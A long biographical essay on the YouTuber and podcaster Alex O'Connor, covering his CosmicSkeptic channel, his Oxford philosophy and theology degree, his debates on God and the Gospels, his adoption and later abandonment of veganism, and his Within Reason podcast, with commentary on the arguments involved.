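# Alex O'Connor's career, from the CosmicSkeptic channel to the Within Reason podcast

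## The CosmicSkeptic channel and the Oxford degree, 2013 to 2021

Alex O'Connor (born 1999) is an English YouTuber and podcaster who covers philosophy and religion. He began as a teenager under the name CosmicSkeptic, took a degree in philosophy and theology at St John's College, Oxford, and now hosts the interview podcast Within Reason. *Alex O'Connor*, a short biography on the website of the interview series Closer To Truth, describes him as an agnostic atheist, meaning that he does not believe in God but does not claim to know that there is none. His audience is large and, for this subject, unusually young. In *The new faces of unbelief for Generation Z* (The Freethinker, 2024), Samuel McKee, who organises debates in British schools, describes an event at a Buckinghamshire grammar school where some 500 pupils and staff were waiting to hear O'Connor and a Cambridge professor discuss free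 will. Sixth-formers crowded round O'Connor for selfies, while nobody recognised the professor. McKee, an admirer who had booked O'Connor for the event, attributes his popularity to his fluency, his willingness to change his mind in public, and the fact that many viewers grew up alongside him. But *(Dis)Believing and Belonging*, a study of young British atheists, points out that the young are also the age group in Britain most likely to choose "No religion" in surveys, and the famous atheists were mostly old enough to be their parents or grandparents.

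### New Atheism on YouTube

O'Connor took up New Atheism, the combative public criticism of religion that followed bestsellers by Sam Harris (2004), Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett (both 2006), and Christopher Hitchens (2007). Isomaa (2024), in *How to Think like an Atheist*, describes it as an "evangelical" atheism that attacked religion on moral as well as intellectual grounds and campaigned for science and secularism. Most of its arguments against God were old, but its tone was newer, as was its proponents' confidence that argument could persuade many believers to give up their faith.

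YouTube opened in 2005, so the site and the movement grew at the same time. Users posted recordings of the famous authors' debates, often illegally, and soon began making their own videos. Hitchens died in 2011, so a teenager of O'Connor's generation who discovered him a few years later did so through books and old footage. In New Humanist's *From atheist YouTuber to praying for divine revelation*, a profile from summer 2025, O'Connor still brings up the 2009 debate in which Hitchens and Stephen Fry took on a Catholic archbishop and a Conservative politician over whether the Catholic Church is a force for good. O'Connor had himself been an altar server, and Woods (2026), in *In conversation with Alex O'Connor*, reports that such debates swept him up in his teens. O'Connor also gave the podcaster Jay Shetty a less flattering explanation in *Alex O'Connor* (2026), suggesting that a boy who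 liked arguing with teachers about his shoes was bound to enjoy the theatre of the debates.

The first stars of atheist YouTube, AronRa and Thunderf00t, made their names in the late 2000s with long series debunking creationism. Isomaa followed sixty-five atheist channels from June 2018 to December 2021, almost exactly the years of O'Connor's degree. Americans were the largest group, followed by Britons, and about three-quarters of the creators were men. Only seven of the channels made educational videos about philosophy, compared with seventeen for science and seventeen for religion.

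Those who did make philosophy videos shared a method. They set out an opponent's argument as a syllogism, a short list of premises leading to a conclusion, and then looked for a false premise or a fallacy. One of Isomaa's examples comes from Stephen Woodford, a British friend of O'Connor's who runs the channel Rationality Rules. Woodford was answering the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, who argues that if the universe began to exist, something caused it to, and that the only alternative is a universe popping into being for no reason. Woodford replied that the universe may never have begun, just as Craig says God never began. The reply is quick and effective, though strictly it challenges only whether the universe had a beginning, not Craig's claim that if it did, something caused it.

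Much of the appeal of these videos is that viewers need no background to follow them. The drawback, according to Isomaa, is that they rarely mention particular thinkers unless they are answering one, and have almost nothing to do with current philosophical writing. Isomaa is generalising across many channels and cites CosmicSkeptic only as an example of a channel name that reflects its owner's unbelief, so the description may fit O'Connor's videos better or worse than it fits Woodford's. It does describe the kind of videos through which O'Connor learned to argue before he went to Oxford.

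### From skateboarding to the paradox of prayer

O'Connor's YouTube account dates from 2013, the year he turned fourteen, and his first uploads were about skateboarding. CosmicSkeptic began as a channel about ideas when he was seventeen, between the spring of 2016 and the spring of 2017. Both dates are given as the start of his time on YouTube. *Alex O'Connor* (2026), a profile by the American campaign group the Freedom From Religion Foundation (FFRF), gives the same sequence and describes him commenting at seventeen on philosophy, religion and the 2016 US presidential election. *Cosmic Skeptic interview*, published in the student newspaper The Oxford Blue in August 2020, credits him with four years of philosophy videos, which also points to 2016. O'Connor too says he started at seventeen, but specifies that he means the kind of videos he makes today.

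New Humanist identifies the first of these as "The Paradox of Prayer – Why Praying Is Pointless". It opens with a greeting from "your friendly neighbourhood atheist". The magazine's interviewer found it far more of a lecture and a performance than O'Connor's later work, though he could already talk without hesitation.

Philosophers usually use "paradox of prayer" to mean a difficulty about asking God for things. Suppose God knows what is best and always does it. Then a prayer asks either for something God was going to do anyway, so it makes no difference, or for something God has judged to be worse, which a good God will refuse. Either way, asking seems pointless. Thomas Aquinas answered in the thirteenth century that people do not pray to change God's plan, since God may have planned from the start to give certain things in response to prayer. On that view, the request is part of what makes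 granting it best, so prayer can make a difference even if God always planned to grant it. Anyone who wants to keep the paradox has to address why a good God would make help depend on a request, which is a harder and more interesting argument than the video's title suggests.

Contradictions in the Bible were another early theme. The Gospels differ, for example, on which women found the empty tomb. John names Mary Magdalene, Matthew has two Marys, and Mark has three women. Sceptics infer that witnesses who cannot agree on something so simple should not be trusted about a resurrection. In *Alex O'Connor on God, debating, and his time at Oxford*, a May 2025 interview with Cherwell, another Oxford student newspaper, O'Connor called this material "Reddit-tier stuff". He now thinks it ridiculous to suppose that the discrepancy means anything, which is one small part of a wider change in how he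 reads Christianity. He told Shetty that the early videos were "edgy" and did quite well by the standards of the time. The Freethinker similarly describes both O'Connor and Woodford as starting out with more mockery and a good deal of imitation of their heroes.

O'Connor's election commentary did not lead to a lasting move into politics. Channel 4 News once labelled him a "free speech activist", and in 2019 he released a long video debate with Douglas Murray, a conservative writer whose views on immigration and Islam have drawn a lot of criticism. When The Oxford Blue asked about the video, he defended it by saying that taking a view seriously is different from making it legitimate. He said he had wanted to raise challenges that other interviewers had not, and had kept the tone cordial because a guest on the defensive gives worse answers. But he ruled out a move into politics, explaining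 that he could defend free expression as a general principle but was not much good at saying what should happen in a particular case. He gave much the same reason two years later in Cherwell's *In Conversation with CosmicSkeptic* (2022), after a commenter had urged him to return to politics. He said he had nothing original to offer on the subject and could not defend his views if challenged.

### Two sets of A-levels

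O'Connor was failing at school when he made some of his early videos. English pupils usually take A-level exams in three subjects at eighteen, and universities choose their students largely on the results. O'Connor's main subjects were mathematics, further mathematics and physics, and he also took critical thinking. By his own account, he got a U, the grade below the lowest pass, in all three main subjects. He had stopped going to class, preferring to skateboard and use the school recording studio, and he slept through an exam that began at one in the afternoon.

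He then took a second set of A-levels in humanities subjects. He gave Shetty several reasons. English law required him to stay in education until eighteen. He had ambitious friends who had wanted to go to Oxford for years, and who laughed when he joked about going too. Dawkins and Hitchens had both studied there. The channel was another reason, because he felt odd debating the existence of God on the internet while flunking school, and thought he had better prove that he knew what he was talking about. He told Cherwell in 2025 that if his first exams had gone well, he would have gone on to something scientific and had a different career.

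This account comes from O'Connor himself, years afterwards, and he may have polished it a little for listeners worried about their exams. The two interviews agree on the failure, the missed exam and the change of subjects. The second set of grades is less certain. The machine-made transcript of the Shetty interview gives them as "ABC", which would be well below the three As that Oxford normally asks for on this course. The transcript may be wrong, or he may have been lucky. New Humanist quotes him as saying that he "scraped" in.

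### Philosophy and theology at St John's

O'Connor finished his three-year degree in Philosophy and Theology at Oxford in 2021, so he must have started in the autumn of 2018, when he already had 150,000 subscribers. The philosophy side of the course teaches students to analyse arguments in areas such as logic, ethics and the theory of knowledge. The theology side is closer to history and literary study. Students read biblical texts, ask who wrote them and for whom, and trace how Christian doctrines developed. The two sides overlap in the philosophy of religion, which examines arguments for and against the existence of God. This was the one part of the course that O'Connor had been practising in public since he was seventeen.

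Most of the important teaching at Oxford takes place in tutorials, where one to three students spend an hour with a tutor discussing work they have prepared from a reading list. Students who have not done the reading have little to discuss, and O'Connor often had not done it. He told Cherwell that he stopped going to lectures after a handful, once he realised they were optional, then watched some online when exams came near. He did the minimum of reading, concentrating on what he thought would come up, and spent the rest of his time on pubs, friends, sleep and making videos. He once emailed a tutor to say that he would not be sitting a collection, a practice exam set by colleges, because he would never choose that question in the real exam and he knew the tutor did not want to mark it.

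O'Connor regrets how he approached General Philosophy, a first-year course on standard problems such as scepticism and free will. His tutor was Amia Srinivasan, who later became widely known for *The Right to Sex*. He remembers sitting in her tutorial without having done the reading, and says he completely wasted the opportunity.

O'Connor was also running a small business while studying for his degree. Sigma Nutrition Radio (2020), introducing him as a guest that June, listed a YouTube channel, a podcast, a blog and talks at conferences abroad. By then, much of what he said in public was about veganism. In November 2020 the Oxford Mail ran a story about his widely viewed TikTok video on Blackbird Leys, the Oxford estate where he grew up. He had told The Oxford Blue that summer that he did not much care about the channel's growth and would hate to have the word "YouTuber" on his gravestone,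 but the channel was his job when he graduated a year later.

He also did some philosophy outside his Oxford course, and Cherwell credits him with co-founding the Socratic Society. He went to the chess club and, more often, the poker society.

O'Connor says that his years of arguing about God on camera did not make the philosophy of religion as easy to study as he had half expected. He gives the example of the week on the problem of evil, the question of how an all-powerful and wholly good God could allow suffering. He could talk about that at any length, but he did not know which articles the examiners wanted him to have read or what angle they wanted him to take.

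The academic debate on evil shows why that matters. J. L. Mackie argued in 1955 that the existence of evil contradicts the existence of such a God. Alvin Plantinga replied that there is no contradiction, because even an all-powerful God may be unable to create free creatures who always choose well. In 1979 William Rowe dropped the charge of contradiction and argued instead that some suffering looks so pointless that it counts as evidence against God. His example was a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and dies slowly without anybody ever knowing. A speaker can spend a whole evening on stage without separating Mackie's claim from Rowe's, but a good exam answer depends mostly on separating them, since Plantinga's reply may dispose of the first and leave the second more or less untouched. The YouTube method skips this kind of distinction, if Isomaa is right that its practitioners treat arguments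 as free-standing and seldom ask who made them or what came next.

Boredom hurt O'Connor's studies at least as much as overconfidence did. He found it hard to care about another week on a subject when, as he put it, "I've talked about the problem of evil over and over again." He denies thinking that he already knew it all. He graduated with a 2:1, a respectable upper second, one class below a first. He thinks he could have got a first if he had studied.

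## Debates on God, morality and the treatment of animals

O'Connor found the problem of evil boring at Oxford, but he still uses it. He defended it as one of four claims against a roomful of Christians in January 2025, and he put a version of it to William Lane Craig in May 2026. Organisers book him as the atheist, though his position on God is milder than that label suggests.

### Unconvinced about God, emotivist about morals

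O'Connor can call himself both an agnostic and an atheist because, as he told Woods, agnosticism is about knowledge and atheism is about belief. "Atheist" is still ambiguous, since it can mean not believing in God or, more strongly, believing that there is no God. Woods's summary gives O'Connor the stronger position, but her quotation from him, "I don't say there's no God," fits the weaker one.

Philosophers mostly reserve "atheism" for the belief that God does not exist, and would call someone who is unconvinced an agnostic. O'Connor chooses his label according to his audience. Among orthodox Christians he calls himself an atheist, since he doesn't believe that Jesus was God, and among academics he is more likely to say agnostic. He also told Woods that he could just as easily argue for God, or for the resurrection, against a panel of atheists.

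O'Connor often describes himself as an emotivist, someone who thinks moral statements express feelings or attitudes and do not report facts. A. J. Ayer gave the view its best-known form in 1936, when he argued that calling a theft wrong adds no information about the theft and is more like describing it in a tone of horror.

Suppose a man beats a dog because he enjoys it. An emotivist can condemn him as strongly as anyone else, try to turn the neighbours against him and support a law to stop him. If the man thinks dogs feel nothing, the emotivist can correct him, because that is a question of fact. But if he knows the dog is in pain and doesn't care, the emotivist cannot say he is mistaken about the world.

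This makes O'Connor an interesting choice to oppose the motion "This house believes without God, all is permissible", as he did at the Durham Union in May 2025. Dieppe (2025), who works for the campaign group Christian Concern, spoke for the motion, and the humanist philosopher Richard Norman was on O'Connor's side. An emotivist can consistently oppose the motion, because "permissible" is itself a moral word, and anyone who calls everything permissible is expressing a tolerance that most atheists do not feel. But an emotivist can't offer the standard that believers usually want from the debate, one that binds people whatever they feel.

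### Arguing from suffering

On Jubilee Media's American debate show *Surrounded*, one guest debates a circle of opponents, who come to the table one at a time while the others can vote to remove whoever is speaking. O'Connor's January 2025 episode set him against 25 Christians, though the Catholic apologist Horn (2025) puts the number at 20 in *Alex O’Connor vs. 20 Christians (My Response)*. O'Connor defended four claims: that suffering makes God's existence unlikely, that God commanded genocide in the Bible, that the evidence for the resurrection is insufficient, and that Jesus never claimed to be God. Horn, who had applied unsuccessfully to be one of the opponents, thought O'Connor did better than they did overall.

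The first two claims look awkward for an emotivist, and Horn suggests pointing out that genocide isn't objectively wrong on O'Connor's own theory. O'Connor replies that he is offering an internal critique, which doesn't require him to believe in objective evil. He asks what the world would be like if the loving and all-powerful God of Christianity existed, and finds more suffering than he would expect.

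O'Connor prefers to talk about animals, whose pain is hard to explain as a consequence of free will. One participant replied that animals belong to a fallen world, and was unsure whether they feel pain. O'Connor asked whether the man would intervene if O'Connor started strangling a dog, keeping it alive so that it would suffer. The man said he would. O'Connor's question is why God does not intervene when a decent person would.

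Horn replies that people who left Earth for another planet would not first kill every remaining animal to spare it pain, so they must think animal life is worth having despite the suffering. He also argues that evidence can be outweighed. A man who weighs 600 pounds is unlikely to be a world-class athlete, but learning that he has won a sumo tournament would change that judgment. Likewise, if other arguments prove that God exists, the suffering must have some point.

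The sumo reply is sound, but everything then depends on those other arguments. The abandoned planet is less convincing because departing humans can only leave the animals alone or kill them, whereas an all-powerful God could presumably have made a gentler world. Horn would say that real animals could not exist in such a world, but he would need to establish that.

O'Connor debated Craig at the Royal Institution in London on 5 May 2026. The Panpsycast's *The Question of God* advertised the event as an attempt to break the impasse between God and atheism. According to Premier Unbelievable (2026), a Christian debate programme on which O'Connor is a regular, Craig argued from the beginning of the universe, the fine-tuning of its physical laws, moral values and the resurrection. O'Connor questioned whether the universe had a beginning. Woodford had attacked the same point in Craig's argument on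 YouTube, but in this debate Craig could reply.

Craig has long argued that the past cannot be infinite, because an infinite series of events could never have reached the present. The usual reply is that an infinite past has no starting point and every past event happened a finite time ago, so nothing ever had to cross an infinite span of time to get here. The discussion then moved to whether a loving God could allow millions of years of predation.

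O'Connor has also spoken at the Oxford Union, and The Freethinker has a picture of him debating there in 2023. In *God is a Delusion*, a speech to the Union, he discussed the search for agency and design in the world and again brought up suffering. The speech was probably part of the debate on "This House Believes God is a Delusion". The sociologist Phil Zuckerman took part in that debate, according to Pitzer College's *The Dapper Debater*. O'Connor also opposes the British monarchy and has debated it with Piers Morgan.

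### From counting contradictions to reading the New Testament

As a teenager, O'Connor used the Gospels mainly as a source of contradictions. He told Cherwell that his later change in attitude was a "vibe shift", with no single argument behind it. He became curious about why anyone wrote such a narrative, why at least three other people did the same, and what sort of experience led Paul to write to churches. He was no longer satisfied with dismissing the writers as illiterate peasants, since illiteracy would only make the books harder to explain.

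O'Connor still uses discrepancies between the Gospels, but now to ask what an author was trying to do. This is much closer to what theology students learn than comparing how many women each Gospel places at the tomb. On *Surrounded*, he asked a Christian what the two thieves crucified beside Jesus had said. In Luke, one of them defends Jesus. In Mark and Matthew, which O'Connor takes to be earlier, both mock him. O'Connor argued that Luke had invented the repentant thief to make a theological point, and that a writer willing to do that might do it elsewhere. The Christian objected that O'Connor was assuming invention. Horn adds that both thieves could have mocked Jesus at first before one changed his mind. That is possible, and Luke may also have had another source, so O'Connor has shown a motive for invention more than invention itself.

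His debate with the American pastor Cliffe Knechtle, recorded in December 2024, concerned Matthew 27:52–53, which raises the same problem more sharply. In these verses, tombs break open when Jesus dies, and many dead holy people rise, walk into Jerusalem and appear to many. No other Gospel includes the story, and no other writer of the period mentions it, though such an event would have astonished the city. A Christian can insist that it happened and explain the silence, or can treat it as symbolic. The symbolic reading is more comfortable, but it raises the question of how to tell that this resurrection is symbolic and that of Jesus, in the next chapter, is not.

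O'Connor's interest has not made him a Christian. He told Cherwell that he was "besotted" with Jesus as a historical person but did not believe that Jesus had claimed to be God. He has also lost patience with some of his old allies, and said that the God the New Atheists imagine "is not real to anybody". His interviewer objected that this God follows from the Bible. O'Connor conceded much of this, since he still agrees with the New Atheists about the God of the Old Testament. But he thinks it shallow to say the same of Jesus, and he pointed out that the objection does not apply to a Gnostic, who believes that Jesus is divine and that the Old Testament God is a different, lesser being.

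Atheists have more reason to resist what O'Connor now says about arguments for God. He thinks it is too easy to find a flaw in each argument separately, because together they may make up for one another's weaknesses. The philosopher Antony Flew, then an atheist, objected to this kind of reasoning in the 1960s, saying that ten leaky buckets hold no more water than one. Flew is right about proofs, which fail if a single premise is false. But evidence can add up, provided the arguments don't all fail for the same reason. O'Connor says only that atheists have to address the combined case, which he still finds unconvincing.

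### David Wood and the clips

In 2025 O'Connor debated David Wood, an American Christian apologist, on "Did Jesus claim to be God?" Scrivener's *Alex O’Connor vs David Wood* records that the debate took place at the Bless God Summit and that Ruslan KD moderated it. Heschmeyer's *SHOCKINGLY STRONG (and a lil cringe) Moments* gives the fullest account of the arguments, from a Catholic point of view.

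Wood pointed to Old Testament passages that seem to contain two divine figures. In Genesis 19, for instance, the Lord rains down fire from the Lord out of heaven. If Jews already accepted a second figure who was also God, Jesus could have claimed to be that figure without using the words "I am God". O'Connor replied that the evidence for this belief comes largely from rabbis writing after Jesus's time, so it may have been a fringe idea. Heschmeyer countered by citing Philo of Alexandria, a Jewish contemporary of Jesus who wrestled with the same passages, though Philo insisted there was strictly only one God.

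O'Connor argued that Jesus could have God's authority without being God, because the authority was delegated to him. Christians often argue that Jesus must be God because he does things only God can do, such as forgiving sins and judging the world. But in John's Gospel the Father gives Jesus his authority, and Jesus passes some of it on when he tells the disciples that if they forgive people's sins, those sins are forgiven. If forgiving sins proves that Jesus is God, it seems to prove that the disciples are too.

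Heschmeyer thinks this is largely right, and says he uses a version of it himself to defend Catholic priests, who also forgive sins. He objects to O'Connor's next step, which relies on the Greek word *kathos*, "just as". Jesus sends the disciples just as the Father sent him, so O'Connor concludes that the two relationships must be alike. But in John 5, people are to honour the Son *kathos* they honour the Father. If the word means "in exactly the same way", Jesus is claiming the honour due to God, and if it doesn't, the disciples' mission reveals little about what Jesus was. O'Connor can still argue that forgiving sins doesn't prove divinity, but he needs better evidence than *kathos* to show that Jesus saw himself as one more messenger.

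Other Christians also criticized how O'Connor uses words. CrossExamined's *Alex O’Connor Misses The Mark On His Distinction Between Types Of Worship* disputes his use of two Greek words, one for bowing down and one for religious service, to argue that Jesus never receives religious service. Scrivener followed his first review with *The MAGIC of Alex O'Connor*, about what he calls O'Connor's three tricks.

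The exchange that O'Connor later described to Cherwell almost certainly comes from this debate. He had argued that Christians should not identify Jesus with the angel of Yahweh, who appears to Moses in the burning bush, and had cited the Letter to the Hebrews, presumably its opening chapter, which places the Son far above the angels. An audience member asked about Hebrews 11, which seems to imply that Moses knew Christ. O'Connor said that Hebrews did have a high Christology, meaning an exalted view of who Jesus was. He said he was still not sure that this made Jesus the angel, but that it was a good point.

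The concession was modest and, given the text, reasonable. Hebrews 11 says that Moses accepted disgrace for the sake of Christ, which he could have done without meeting Christ in the burning bush. The motion was about what Jesus himself had claimed, and a later writer's opinion of him could not settle that. Christians nonetheless made clips of the moment that presented O'Connor as "skewered", though some commenters praised him for admitting the point.

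O'Connor gave this as an example of how to take a good objection, and then said that he was more or less over debates. "They're theatre," he told Cherwell, adding that they mostly test recall and wit, yet viewers take them as the full extent of what a person thinks. As his audience has grown, he has received more comments about which speaker is an idiot, which he says doesn't happen with a podcast.

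The opening of the Wood debate somewhat supports him. Wood spent about a hundred seconds on jokes, mostly mocking O'Connor. O'Connor replied with a joke that waking up opposite a roller coaster to the screams of children had reminded him to read the Old Testament. Heschmeyer devotes a good part of his review to comparing the two routines. O'Connor has still kept performing. He was at Durham in the month the interview appeared, and Premier Unbelievable released his debate with Horn on the resurrection in April 2026, days before he met Craig.

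### *Animal Liberation* and the dog in the gas chamber

O'Connor's atheism led him indirectly to the question of how people should treat animals. Believers kept asking where he got his morals from, so he read some ethics, and then viewers began asking what he thought about veganism. He told the activist Seb Alex, in *Exploring Morality & Ethics with Cosmic Skeptic*, that Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) kept appearing on lists of books he ought to read, but he kept skipping it because he assumed he knew what was in it.

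Peter Singer argues that suffering matters equally whoever experiences it. He calls it speciesism to discount an animal's pain because it isn't human, and compares this to racism. O'Connor liked the coldness of Singer's book and could not find a flaw in its argument. While still eating meat, he made a video called "A Meat Eater's Case for Veganism" and asked viewers what he was missing. He became vegan soon afterwards, partly because the replies were so poor. About six months later he made the same case at a rationalist conference, where some of the audience stood to applaud and others sat with folded arms.

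In December 2021 he set out his main argument for Fasseas and Ellinas, in *The Case for Veganism*. It starts from something most listeners already believe, and it goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to force a dog into a gas chamber without a very good reason.
2. If that is wrong for a dog but acceptable for a pig, some difference between the two must justify it.
3. No difference between them does.
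4. So it is wrong to force a pig into a gas chamber without a very good reason.
5. Liking bacon is not a very good reason.
6. So it is wrong to do it for bacon.

The gas chamber is literal, since British slaughterhouses stun most of their pigs with carbon dioxide. To support the third step, O'Connor asks people to imagine the dog turning slowly into a pig, with its fur, colour and tail changing a little at a time, and to say when gassing it becomes acceptable. Being unable to name that point doesn't prove that there is no relevant difference between the animals, since nobody can name the moment at which a child becomes an adult either, and children and adults still differ. The thought experiment works better as a way of considering each difference in turn, because almost nobody wants to say that a different tail makes the gassing acceptable.

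A meat-eater could also avoid inconsistency by deciding that gassing dogs is fine. O'Connor accepts that someone who cares only about themselves has a consistent position, but replies that such a person would be alarming to be around. He told Seb Alex that his own theory of what "wrong" means didn't matter for everyone else, because whatever reason they gave for not harming humans would also apply to animals.

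That is nearly true for an emotivist. Peter Geach pointed out in the 1960s that someone who says "if it is wrong to gas a dog, it is wrong to gas a pig" isn't expressing disapproval of anything. Emotivists therefore have to explain why a person who accepts that sentence and disapproves of gassing dogs is committed to disapproving of gassing pigs. Simon Blackburn's answer is that the "if" sentence expresses disapproval of having the first attitude without the second. O'Connor takes a shortcut by calling the inconsistency "purely descriptive", meaning that the listener is treating two creatures differently while unable to say how they differ.

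He gave Fasseas and Ellinas four further reasons for people unmoved by the moral argument: climate change, pandemics, antibiotic resistance and personal health. The arguments about pandemics and antibiotic resistance depend directly on factory farming, where crowding helps disease spread and farmers use large amounts of antibiotics. The moral case is also strongest against factory farming, because the suffering is enormous and people get a taste they like in return. Even someone who counts human pleasure has trouble concluding that it outweighs the suffering.

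O'Connor was already less sure about killing an animal that had lived well. He said that if farming went back to how it was a few centuries ago, there might still be a philosophical question, but it would not be the focus of his career. He wanted a law that would abolish factory farming and leave people free to eat meat.

Tom Regan, the philosopher whose work Seb Alex was reading at the time, held that animals have rights that no benefit to others can override. O'Connor doubted that such rights exist and regarded rights as useful tools for reducing suffering. On Regan's view, eating a pig is wrong even if abstaining changes nothing, but if suffering is what counts, it matters a great deal whether abstaining reduces it.

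### The end of the vegan diet

In October 2022, O'Connor still described himself to Cherwell as a philosophy communicator "turned vegan advocate". He had once promised viewers that his channel would not become a vegan advocacy channel, but his interviewer thought that advocacy was now much of its purpose. In February 2023, he announced that he was no longer vegan. Plant Based News quotes him as "re-evaluating his ethical position on eating animals" and notes that he had been due to speak at that year's Vegan Camp Out.

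GenV's *Why Do Vegans Stop Being Vegan?*, a hostile reply from a vegan campaign group, quotes more of the announcement. O'Connor said he had struggled to stay healthy on a plant-based diet and was eating mainly seafood. He apologised to people he might have influenced. He still regarded animals as "morally worthy beings whose interests ethically matter" and still opposed factory farming, but doubted that being vegan was the best way to end it.

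O'Connor changed his practice more than his argument. He started eating animals again and stopped campaigning for others not to. He still believed that animals matter and kept his conclusion about factory farms, but he was no longer confident that these views oblige a person to be vegan. His remarks in 2021 had already allowed for that position, although few people who had heard him call meat-eating evil would have expected it.

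GenV objects that O'Connor's account of his health was too vague for anyone to check, and that the word "seafood" lets people avoid thinking about fish. Its main complaint is that he talked about factory farms but avoided the killing. The group also argues that even if boycotts achieve nothing, that does not justify buying animal products, just as people refrain from shoplifting because they think stealing is wrong, not because they expect to lower the national rate.

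This is a good reply to someone who agrees with Regan. O'Connor never did, so he can say that shoplifting harms a particular shop, whereas one person's lunch may make no difference to any animal. But every meat-eater he ever argued with could use the same excuse, and it doesn't identify a moral difference between the dog and the pig.

GenV also argues that boycotts work, citing bans on battery cages and fur farms and the spread of plant-based food. The food is fair evidence, since companies make it because people buy it. The bans, however, are laws, and meat-eaters can campaign for laws too, which is close to what O'Connor was recommending in 2021. Sentientism's *CosmicSkeptic*, a profile by a group that wants moral concern for every being that can feel, accepts that he still opposes factory farming but concludes that he seems to have withdrawn his practical concern from many of the animals.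 In April 2025, two years after the announcement, O'Connor was still doubtful and released a video titled "I'm Not Convinced Veganism Will Work".

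## The Within Reason podcast since 2019

O'Connor started The Cosmic Skeptic Podcast in the spring of 2019, during his first year at Oxford. The second episode, with the American sceptic Michael Shermer, came out on 11 April. Later that month, the atheist broadcaster Matt Dillahunty talked about the foundations of ethics and then about veganism, which he had never discussed at length in this format, according to the episode notes in Metacast's *Within Reason* (2019). In May, O'Connor talked for two and three-quarter hours with another atheist YouTuber, who thought morality was objective. They had disagreed about this since 2017 but agreed by the end of the conversation.

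O'Connor soon spoke with authors he had grown up reading on the podcast. Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* he had once avoided reading, was a guest in July 2019, and Richard Dawkins followed in September. At least five of the first sixteen episodes were about veganism or animal rights.

### The new name

The podcast was a sideline for its first four years. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Within Reason* lists no episodes between November 2020 and April 2022, a gap that covers the end of O'Connor's degree, and none between June 2022 and March 2023. He had made only twenty episodes when he returned on 12 March 2023, a month after announcing that he was no longer vegan. After that, he published almost every week.

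The podcast's name changed at about the same time. The description of one of the two episodes released on 12 March, a discussion of the problem of evil, still uses the old name in the podcast's own feed, Cosmic Skeptic Podcast (2023). By 2 April, O'Connor was asking listeners to support Within Reason. The March description calls one guest "a (then) protestant", so O'Connor had probably recorded the conversation some time before, and the name may have changed slightly earlier than these dates suggest.

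O'Connor gave no reason for the new name in these episode notes. One likely reason is that he chose "Cosmic Skeptic" as a teenager for a channel attacking religion, and it no longer suited a podcast whose other guest on 12 March was Robert Barron, a Catholic bishop, talking about the search for meaning. O'Connor still uses CosmicSkeptic as his social media handle.

He reached episode 100 in March 2025 and episode 158 in June 2026. He averaged about three episodes a month in the first two years under the new name and has averaged nearly four since.

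### An hour or two with one guest

A typical episode lasts one to two hours and has one guest, who often has a new book out. O'Connor usually starts by asking what the guest's central term means, then looks for something else the guest must believe if that answer is right.

In April 2020, O'Connor interviewed the South African philosopher David Benatar, an antinatalist, who thinks it is wrong to have children. Benatar's best-known argument compares a person who exists with one who never does. For the person who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If that person had never existed, the absence of their pain would be good, even with nobody there to enjoy it, but the absence of their pleasure would not be bad, because nobody would be missing out. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over any life with some pain in it, and no disadvantage.

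O'Connor and Benatar debated whether someone who is against birth must also be in favour of death. Benatar argues in his published work that they need not be, because people who already exist have an interest in going on living. A life can therefore be bad enough not to start and still good enough to continue. This position is consistent, but it leaves his comparison of pleasure and pain open to attack. If the absence of pleasure is bad only when somebody is deprived of it, it is unclear why the absence of pain should be good when nobody is spared it. A critic who treats the two alike can reject his conclusion about birth without saying anything about death.

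In June 2026, O'Connor interviewed Keith Frankish, a British philosopher who defends illusionism about consciousness, on *Within Reason*. Frankish accepts that people see colours and feel pain, but thinks the private inner quality these experiences seem to have is an illusion. The usual objection is that an illusion has to appear to somebody, and this appearing seems to be what he denies. Judging by the chapter titles, O'Connor raises the objection after 28 minutes, in "Isn't Introspection Itself a Private Experience?", and is still discussing it nearly an hour and a half later, in "What Illusion Is Actually Happening?"

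An illusionist can reply that the brain wrongly represents itself as having these inner qualities, and that this misrepresentation need not have an inner quality of its own. The reply is easier to accept for colours than for pain, because a pain that only seems to hurt is still very unpleasant. O'Connor spent about 34 minutes of the two hours on pain, more than most debates would leave for one difficulty.

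O'Connor told New Humanist, "I do think I'm a good interviewer," adding that he knows how to put the right questions to the right kind of person. He told Cherwell that he doubted he could make an original contribution to philosophy but was very good at spotting exactly why somebody was failing to understand something. He thinks a good guest is enthusiastic, friendly, happy to pursue tangents and willing to admit ignorance. He dislikes interviewing people who seem to have written a book for the sake of it and would rather not be on the press tour. He says his best interviews have been with friends.

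This also explains why he finds that podcasts attract less abuse than debates, which he had largely lost interest in by then. A debater who arrives with something to prove looks foolish when the opponent makes a good point, and O'Connor compares this to a boxer who boasts before a fight and is then knocked out. A podcast guest hasn't boasted, and the audience doesn't have to pick a winner. But friendliness can make it harder to press a guest who is avoiding the question.

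### Peter Hitchens walks out

The most-watched encounter of O'Connor's career was an interview with Peter Hitchens in the autumn of 2023 about drugs, secularism and the monarchy, which went wrong. Hitchens, a columnist for The Mail on Sunday, is a monarchist, an opponent of drug decriminalisation and the younger brother of Christopher Hitchens, with whom he disagreed about God. In *The War We Never Fought*, he argues that the British authorities gave up seriously punishing drug possession decades ago, so nobody can say that prohibition has failed.

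According to New Humanist, Hitchens announced 42 minutes in that he was fed up with talking about drug decriminalisation. He then spent 17 minutes berating O'Connor while standing out of shot and trying to leave. He said he had been invited under false pretences, spoke of his "active dislike" of O'Connor, and told him, "I never ever want to see you again." O'Connor was baffled but calmly defended himself. New Humanist calls the charge of false pretences erroneous, though it does not quote the invitation Hitchens received.

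The Oxford Mail reported the walkout on 10 October, and the audio appeared on the podcast's feed on 16 October (Cosmic Skeptic, 2023). Hitchens continued to complain on X. By the summer of 2025, the video had 3.5 million views, nearly three times the channel's subscriber count at the time. According to The Freethinker, the episode only improved O'Connor's reputation. O'Connor told New Humanist that "it was entertaining," and he was still answering questions about it in a Q&A in March 2025.

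O'Connor came out of it well because he stayed polite, which supports what he says about humility. But the video's popularity is awkward for his view that conversation is better than theatre, because millions of people watched a man's failed attempt to leave a room, far more than have watched any of O'Connor's careful discussions of the Gospels.

### Guests and audience

Religion is still the most common subject, although O'Connor now approaches it largely through historians. Of the 21 episodes he released between 31 January and 4 August 2025, nine were mainly about religion. Their guests included the New Testament scholar Dale Allison on the resurrection, Helen Bond on the women who followed Jesus, and a Mormon YouTuber on Mormonism. Four episodes were mainly with or about physicists, one was about Donald Trump, and none was about veganism. The last guest to discuss veganism before O'Connor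 gave it up was the campaigner Ed Winters, in the April 2022 episode "Veganism Reconsidered".

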